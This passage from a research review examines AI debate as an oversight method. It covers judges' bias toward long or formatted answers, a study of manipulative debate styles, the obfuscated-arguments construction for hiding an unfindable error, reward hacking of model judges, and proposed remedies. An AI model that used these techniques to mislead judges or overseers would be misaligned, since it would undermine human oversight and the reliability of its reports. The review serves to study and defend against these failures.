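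Soumik also checked whether the judges could recognise when extra length was useful. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other was missing about 60% of its text. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that always preferred shorter text would have failed this check, so a simple preference for brevity doesn't explain Claude's result on the padded pairs.

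But neither set includes a pair in which the longer answer is less correct. In the padded pairs both answers are equally good, and in the truncated pairs the longer one is better. A judge might use length only to break ties and ignore it when one answer is plainly wrong.

Another test suggests that a bias toward padding and an inability to spot wrong answers are separate weaknesses. It used 200 pairs of responses in which one was clearly better but the other had some superficial appeal. With a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response 83.5% of the time and Llama 66.5%, although the two had almost the same bias toward padding. Claude, which had no such bias, scored 74.0%. In the toy model, this means that two judges can give length the same weight and still differ greatly in the weight they give to correctness.

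Long answers from language models often also have headings and bullet points. Soumik tested the effect of formatting separately, using pairs that had the same content as plain prose and as formatted text. Four of the five judges preferred the formatted version, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. Of the three judges that favoured padding, two had a stronger bias toward formatting than toward padding. In studies that compare naturally long and short answers without controlling for layout, what looks like an effect of length may therefore be an effect of formatting.

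### When only the wrong answer becomes wordier

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a long wrong argument against a short right one. The researchers took pairs of responses from a benchmark of human preferences, kept only the pairs with verifiable answers, and had another model make the rejected response wordier. The judge was Qwen3 4B, a small model that can answer at once or think first. They report its consistency, which falls when an edit that should not matter changes the verdict.

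| Qwen3 4B as judge | Hard conversational pairs | Reasoning pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 59.5 | 88.3 | 73.9 |
| Thinks first | 71.9 | 95.1 | 83.5 |

Nearly all of the damage was on the conversational pairs, where the better response often wins on a subtle point. On the reasoning pairs, which are closer to proofs and code, the judge was fairly steady even when it answered at once. It was then less steady when the researchers only swapped the order of the two responses, with a consistency of 76.4 on the same kind of pair.

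Thinking before judging reduced the effect of wordiness, as it did with Hunyuan's persuasion, but didn't eliminate it. On the conversational pairs, the thinking judge was less consistent after the rewording than after any other change Jayarao and colleagues tried, including adding irrelevant sentences and false claims about what most people prefer.

A consistency score is limited evidence here because it counts changed verdicts without showing how many went to the longer, wrong response. Some verdicts would also change if the judge saw the same pair again. A better measure would be how often the judge chose the right response before and after the rewording.

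### Longer cases in debates judged by people

The judges so far were all models, and most were not judging debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested 369 people on debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and each gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. Each participant judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a small bonus for correctly deciding who was guilty.

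From the four original debates, the researchers made 64 more in which one side used a manipulative style. There were four styles:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to an early claim
- logical fallacies
- unnecessary jargon
- verbosity

Each style appeared equally often on the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's side, so this design can separate a preference for the style from a preference for the truth.

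Across all four styles, people's verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for verbosity alone was the largest of the four, at 11.1 points (interval: −0.8 to 22.3). It fell just short of statistical significance before correction for testing four styles (p = 0.052) and well short afterward (p = 0.209). Only about 74 people saw a verbose debate. The data are compatible with both a large effect and no effect, and they are not evidence that verbosity works better than jargon or fallacies.

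Even a firm result for verbosity would not have isolated the effect of length, because the verbose side got a second reason, with its own facts and an explanation of how they supported the case. The structure of the debates suggests that this added two sentences to a three-sentence argument and two more to a five-sentence rebuttal. A judge who has heard another relevant fact has some justification for moving toward the side that presented it.

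Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's text as it was in the original debate, so the opponent never answered the extra reason. This keeps the comparison tidy, but it removes the protection that debate is supposed to offer, because a live opponent could have pointed out that the extra reason was weak.

The way the debates were chosen also made an effect more likely. Before the human study, six models judged every manipulated debate. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The human results are valid for these debates because the participants played no part in the selection, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary long arguments that nobody has selected for persuasiveness.

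People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a side may be more willing to call it manipulative.

### Newer models as judges

The six models that screened these debates include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest judges in any of these studies. Liu and colleagues used the models' verdicts only to select debates, but published all the verdicts. In eight of the 16 verbose debates, the side arguing for the wrong suspect wrote more.

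| Judge | Original debates judged correctly, out of 4 | Changed from right to wrong when the wrong side was longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 of 4 |

The second column counts only debates based on a story the model had first judged correctly. GPT-5.4 was the best judge of the original debates and the easiest to mislead with a longer wrong case. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change its verdict in any of the 16 verbose debates, but it was wrong about two of the four stories and stayed wrong when the correct side's argument was longer.

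These counts suggest that newer models aren't immune, but they don't measure how large the problem is. Each model gave only one verdict per debate, so some changes may be random. The selection rule discarded any debate in which a model moved the other way, so the random changes that remained would look like persuasion.

GPT-5.4's changes also don't seem specific to length. When the wrong side used one of the other three styles, the model changed to the wrong verdict in 17 of 24 debates (71%), close to the rate for verbosity, six of eight (75%). Its original verdicts may have been so uncertain that any rewriting of the wrong side could change them. These debates don't show how the model would judge a proof with a checkable error, because none of them contained anything as decisive as 41 × 41 = 1681.

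### The missing experiment

The studies leave different gaps:

| Study | What becomes longer | Is the longer side wrong? | Does the extra text add content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A persuader's message | Always | Not in the filler tests |
| Ko and colleagues | One reply out of five | Always | Yes |
| Agarwal and Khanna | Both sides equally | Neither side is longer by design | Yes |
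| Soumik | One of two equivalent answers | Neither answer is meant to be wrong | It isn't meant to |
| Jayarao and colleagues | The rejected response | Always | It is meant to add words |
| Liu and colleagues | One side of a debate | Half the time | Yes, an extra reason |

None of these studies compares short and long versions of both right and wrong arguments while keeping the content fixed. To do this, researchers would take problems with known answers, write a short and a long version of each argument, and show judges every combination.

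The combinations matter because the explanations predict different results for them. The next table shows the share of right verdicts that two of the explanations predict when long arguments are four times as long as short ones. The first column of predictions comes from the toy model. The second assumes the extreme case where the judge never finds the flaw in a long argument and then guesses.

| Right argument | Wrong argument | Length as a sign of effort | Too many claims to check |
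|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 73% | 73% |
| Short | Long | 58% | 50% |
| Long | Short | 84% | 73% |
| Long | Long | 73% | 50% |

Most existing tests compare only the first two rows, where both explanations predict a loss. The last two rows would distinguish the explanations. If the judge treats length as a sign of effort, a long right argument should gain as much as a long wrong one, and two long arguments should cancel out. If the judge runs out of checks, a long right argument should gain nothing, and two long arguments should be as bad as a long wrong one alone.

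To test whether additional reasons make an argument more persuasive, the experiment would need one long version that makes the same points in more words and another that adds reasons. If only the version with added reasons is more persuasive than the short one, the judge is responding to content, and the next step would be to let the opponent answer the new reasons. If the advantage then disappears, length is less of a problem in a real debate than when a judge reads two unanswered statements.

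The experiment would need about 145 independent judgements in each condition to detect the difference between 73% and 58% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Detecting the smaller effect of doubling the length, from 73% to 66%, would take about 620. That many judgements are easy to collect with models as judges, but they have to come from many different problems, since repeated verdicts on one problem are not independent.

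Proofs and programs with known errors would be the best material for testing whether longer arguments win even when they are wrong. Researchers could record both which side the judge chose and whether it identified the error, because a judge that picks a short, correct objection without testing it may have been lucky and could just as easily pick a short, false one. They could also compare judges that can run calculations with judges that can only read.

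## Can the rules of a debate remove the advantage of length?

A long wrong argument can win for two reasons. One is that the judge may favour length itself. This bias varies so much between judges that better models, prompts or training can probably reduce it. The other is that the argument may contain an error that nobody in the debate can find. A judge with no length bias would miss that error too, so a rule that removes the advantage of padding may not help the judge find it.

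### An error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the second problem in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. In the debates they ran between people about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but not which step contained the error, and the dishonest debater didn't need to know which step it was either.

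Suppose an argument has 100 plausible steps, and the conclusion depends on all of them. If one step is false, a judge who has time to check only five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Finding nothing wrong is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If half of such arguments are sound and the other half have one false step, five checks that find no error raise the chance that this one is sound from 50% to 51.3%.

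An honest debater who can't find the one false step in a 100-step argument can only tell the judge that each step has a 1% chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound 100-step argument. Since neither can point to a specific flaw, the judge will either accept the flawed argument along with the sound one or reject both.

Cutting the argument into parts doesn't help the honest debater. In the game about counting primes, Bob could always dispute the half of the range with the wrong count because he knew the true one. Here, the honest debater has to guess which half of the argument contains the false step, then which quarter, and so on. After about seven guesses, a single step is left. In 99% of debates that step is true, so the judge rules for the dishonest side.

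Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be very hard to factor. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one was false could factor the number. This example is easier to handle than most, since a judge could learn to distrust any argument whose errors would be that hard to find.

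They also show how to construct such an argument for any false claim F:

1. Pick a statement A that neither side can settle.
2. Claim that A is true, and that A implies F.
3. Support each of these two claims in the same way, using a new statement that neither side can settle.

If A is false, the first claim in step 2 is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. In formal logic, "A implies F" counts as true whenever A is false, so only one of the two claims is false. Each further round doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, and the debater who wrote them doesn't know which one is false.

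Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments on the same questions also grew long. In two examples, the honest side had made about 30 claims with less than half of its argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. These findings are good evidence that the problem exists but don't show much about how common it is. Barnes later confirmed that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

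In the three-reviewer case, the third reviewer avoids the problem by naming the step that fails. If they knew only that the theorem contradicted an established result, they would be in the honest debater's position. They would be right to reject the proof but would have nothing short to show the judge.

### When the truth needs more words

The side that is right sometimes needs more words, as when it must answer a vague objection to a true lemma. The forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* uses the minimum wage as an example. Someone can argue for it in a sentence or two by saying that many people work hard for very little, so the law should guarantee fair pay. According to the post, this argument is mistaken, but a convincing reply would be about as long as a slim textbook on supply and demand. Economists disagree about minimum wages, so the lemma is the clearer example.

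A long refutation also gives a dishonest opponent more to attack. Suppose every step of a 50-step refutation is true, but each has an independent 2% chance of looking false to the judge. At least one step will look false in 64% of such refutations, and the opponent only has to point to it.

One reader replied that debate is supposed to favour short arguments, since every extra step is another place to go wrong. This is correct on average. If each step is independently 99% reliable, a 50-step argument is sound only 61% of the time. Long arguments therefore deserve closer examination, but a short claim shouldn't win by default, because some subjects are complicated and their true explanations are long.

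### Equal word limits

The simplest remedy is to give both sides the same number of words. In the toy model from the previous section, equal lengths remove the length term, and the judge picks the right argument 73% of the time, compared with 32% when the right argument is a single line and the wrong one fills a page. Equal limits don't make the judge better at recognising the right argument by its content, and they don't help it find an error hidden in a short chain of plausible claims.

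Very strict length limits can make arguments too vague. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates from late 2019 in which a claim and its two to four supporting claims had to fit in 250 characters, or about 40 words. Debaters didn't have enough space to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts, and the dishonest side took advantage of this. For example, in a debate about whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts, a debater who writes that "the ice is less dense than water" can later claim to have meant the ice alone or the ice and bubble together, whichever helps their case.

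Barnes and colleagues eased the length limit by letting debaters label a piece of text and then use the label in its place. This saves words when a debater would otherwise repeat the text, but it doesn't help when a reply would need to be as long as a textbook.

### Scores adjusted for length

Another approach is to allow arguments of different lengths and correct the verdict afterwards. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a model judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a reference model, added such a correction in 2024. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one factor, and estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long.

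The same correction works in the toy model. A page is about 33 times as long as the one-line objection, and this difference in length lowers the log-odds of the right verdict from 1 to −0.75. Adding back the lost 1.75 restores the probability of the right verdict to 73%.

This correction depends on knowing how much weight the judge gives to length, which varies widely between judges and tasks. Suppose the correction assumes a weight of 0.5, but the judge's real weight is 0.1. The corrected verdicts then favor short arguments more strongly than the judge originally favored long ones. When a right answer takes a page and the wrong objection takes one line, the corrected log-odds are 1 + 0.35 − 1.75 = −0.4, so the right answer wins only 40% of the time, compared with 79% without the correction.

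A correction for length also can't separate padding from useful detail. This matters more when deciding whether one proof is correct than when ranking chatbots over hundreds of questions. If the judge can't find the error in a 100-step argument, adjusting for its length won't reveal it.

### Training with an opponent

Training a model against a judge can make the judge's weaknesses more harmful, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model supplies the feedback.) When they trained a single model against a model judge, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's real accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect.

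Padding is one of the tricks an opponent could expose, so the result is encouraging. But it concerns ways of exploiting the judge in general and doesn't measure the effect of length separately. An opponent also has to find an error before it can expose it.

### Narrowing the dispute and cross-examination

A debate can stay short even when the full argument is long, provided the judge only has to read the disputed part. Barnes and colleagues turned to this approach because free-form debates failed even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weakest claims. The new rules worked as follows:

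1. Each side supports its position with a few short claims.
2. Each side objects to the other's claims.
3. Each side concedes or challenges the objections against it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The judge decides the whole debate on the final round.

Padding is much less useful under these rules, because text outside the disputed claim has little influence on the verdict. The rules also help when a true answer needs a long explanation, since the honest side only has to expand the part that its opponent attacks.

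Cross-examination then deals with the ambiguity that short statements create. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a particular statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose the meaning that would be most convenient there. In the ice cube example, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the ice" includes the bubble. The dishonest debater must either settle on one meaning early or risk contradicting itself. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes.

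This rule is easy to apply to language models, because a developer can rerun the model on an earlier part of the transcript. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate the rule by using teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate or by letting debaters revise their earlier statements.

Neither rule solves the obfuscated arguments problem. Narrowing works only if someone knows where to look for the error. Cross-examination catches a debater who changes position, but a debater who doesn't know which step is false can defend every step consistently. In theory, cross-examination greatly extends the range of questions debate can settle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to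 verify.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

One way to avoid hidden errors is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) presents a protocol with this requirement in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. The drawback is the amount of writing: for a large program, debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

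Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debate. Their protocol doesn't require the honest side to find the error, only to express the right amount of doubt:

1. A prover answers the question and splits the argument into a few subclaims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too low or too high.
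4. That subclaim becomes the next one to split.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

The prover gains when it bets in the right direction, and gains more the further off the estimate was. In the earlier rounds, the bets depend on whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its probability for the claim above them. The prover also receives a small initial reward that depends on the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer.

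In a simplified, one-round debate over the argument with 100 steps and one unknown error, the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times out of 100, and loses 0.99 if the step is false, so it gains nothing on average. Under the older rules, the dishonest side won whenever nobody could name the false step, but now it has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which it can't do.

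This works only if the estimator knows about as much as the prover. A prover that secretly knew which step was false could pick that step, bet that the estimate of 99% was too high, and gain 0.99. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Irving said that the two sides should be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger prover might be able to hide things from the estimator.

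The protocol suits code review, where it is often easier to suspect a bug than to find it. A programmer who submits an enormous function may not know where its bugs are, and the reviewer may not know either. Under these rules, the reviewer can give the programmer's claims low probabilities without naming a bug. The programmer then has to supply evidence that the code works, such as tests.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

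Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a fixed minimum, while a prover that frequently lies earns less on average. The first half of this result requires the honest argument to be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. They measure this with a number ρ (rho):

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance of error in any one subclaim

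| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ | Doubt about the conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, so most studies do | Errors in about 50 of the 200 | 4 | At most 4% |
| A proof with 100 steps | An error in any step | 100 | Up to 100% |

In the second row, the doubt reaches 100% if exactly one step is always wrong but nobody knows which. An estimator can therefore be sure that a proof fails while giving every step a 99% chance of being true. If the proof is sound, each estimate is off by only 0.01, so the honest prover gains almost nothing by challenging one. The protocol accepts neither sound nor unsound proofs of this kind.

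The stability assumption affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, because a wrong argument still earns little when stability fails. But it excludes much of the work that matters most in this debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name mathematical proofs as a likely example of arguments that depend on every step. In the discussion of the shorter account, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it does not solve the examples in the original work on obfuscated arguments. Barnes also thought that such arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because the honest side can usually find an argument with several independent lines of evidence, but no experiment has settled this.

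The guarantee has other limits:

- It concerns average payoffs over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.
- The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly.
- The minimum reward for honesty shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, it is only 1/256 of the largest unit of reward.
- The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

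The first version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and fixed. The July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*. The prover and estimator began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and debated reading-comprehension questions, while stronger models judged the final claims. The training had little effect. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

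Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. Their experiment is too small to establish this. They used weak models and shallow debates, and they didn't measure obfuscation, so the protocol has yet to be tested on the problem it was designed to solve.

### Removing the contest

If competition gives debaters a reason to mislead, they could cooperate instead. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on finding mistakes in other models' responses. Each cooperating model had to add what the other had missed, name a possible weakness in its own claims and state its confidence. A program checked the models' quotations, and a judge then decided whether the response contained an error.

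Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 4% over a single model when models cooperate and losses of up to 15% when they compete, though their full results include larger gains and losses. They found that competing debaters misread the task in ways that suited them, sounded too confident and raised irrelevant points.

The scores they emphasise give extra weight to finding every error, so a judge can score higher by flagging more responses. The table separates the two parts of the score for one pair of models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

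| Task | Measure | GPT-4o-mini alone | Competition | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | Faulty responses flagged | 98% | 66% | 100% |
| | Flags that are right | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| Checking facts | Faulty responses flagged | 88% | 61% | 94% |
| | Flags that are right | 66% | 72% | 63% |
| Spotting unanswerable questions | Faulty responses flagged | 78% | 39% | 90% |
| | Flags that are right | 64% | 71% | 65% |

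The judge flagged less often when the debaters competed and more often when they cooperated. On the first two tasks, the extra flags came with slightly more false alarms, as happens when a panel requires fewer objections. Only the third task shows a clear improvement over the single model, with more errors found and no loss of precision.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models cooperate to settle disagreements. They took 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a difficult question and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

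| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases with no replies (double consultancy) | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |

Joint resolution clearly beat debate on average, but most of the gain came from one pair of models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, joint resolution scored 56.5%, below the 59.3% for two separate cases. Always trusting the more accurate model of each pair would have scored 64.6% overall, but a user would have to know which model was more accurate.

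The judge also had little to decide, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases. In a detailed check, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. In practice, the models that argued also made the decision, as they do in peer debate, and the judge almost never rejected a wrong answer they agreed on. With stronger judges, ordinary debate scored about three points higher than joint resolution. This fits the finding of Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough.

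Neither study measured the effect of length. Cooperation removes one reason to pad arguments, but a judge biased towards length would still favour whichever model happened to write more. Cooperation also relies on the models being honest, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Even honest models can easily agree on a 100-step argument when neither can detect its error.

### Which remedy for which problem

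| Remedy | Does it reduce the effect of length bias? | Does it help with an error that nobody can find? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal word limits | Yes | No |
| Length-adjusted scores | Yes, if the correction fits the judge | No |
| Narrowing and cross-examination | Probably, since the judge reads less | No |
| Prover-estimator debate | Untested | In theory, for stable arguments |
| Cooperation | Only by removing a motive for padding | No |
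| Checking every step | Yes, if each step gets its own check | Yes, if the checks are reliable |

The remedy in the last row is the least elegant, but it is the only one likely to help with both problems. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough resources could skip the debate, have both sides write out their arguments in full and run a checking model over every step. The checks have to be very accurate, though, because a single false alarm would reject a sound argument, as under the any-objection rule.

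For mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean removes most of that risk, because it accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a debate and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. A formal proof gains no advantage from being thousands of lines long. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.
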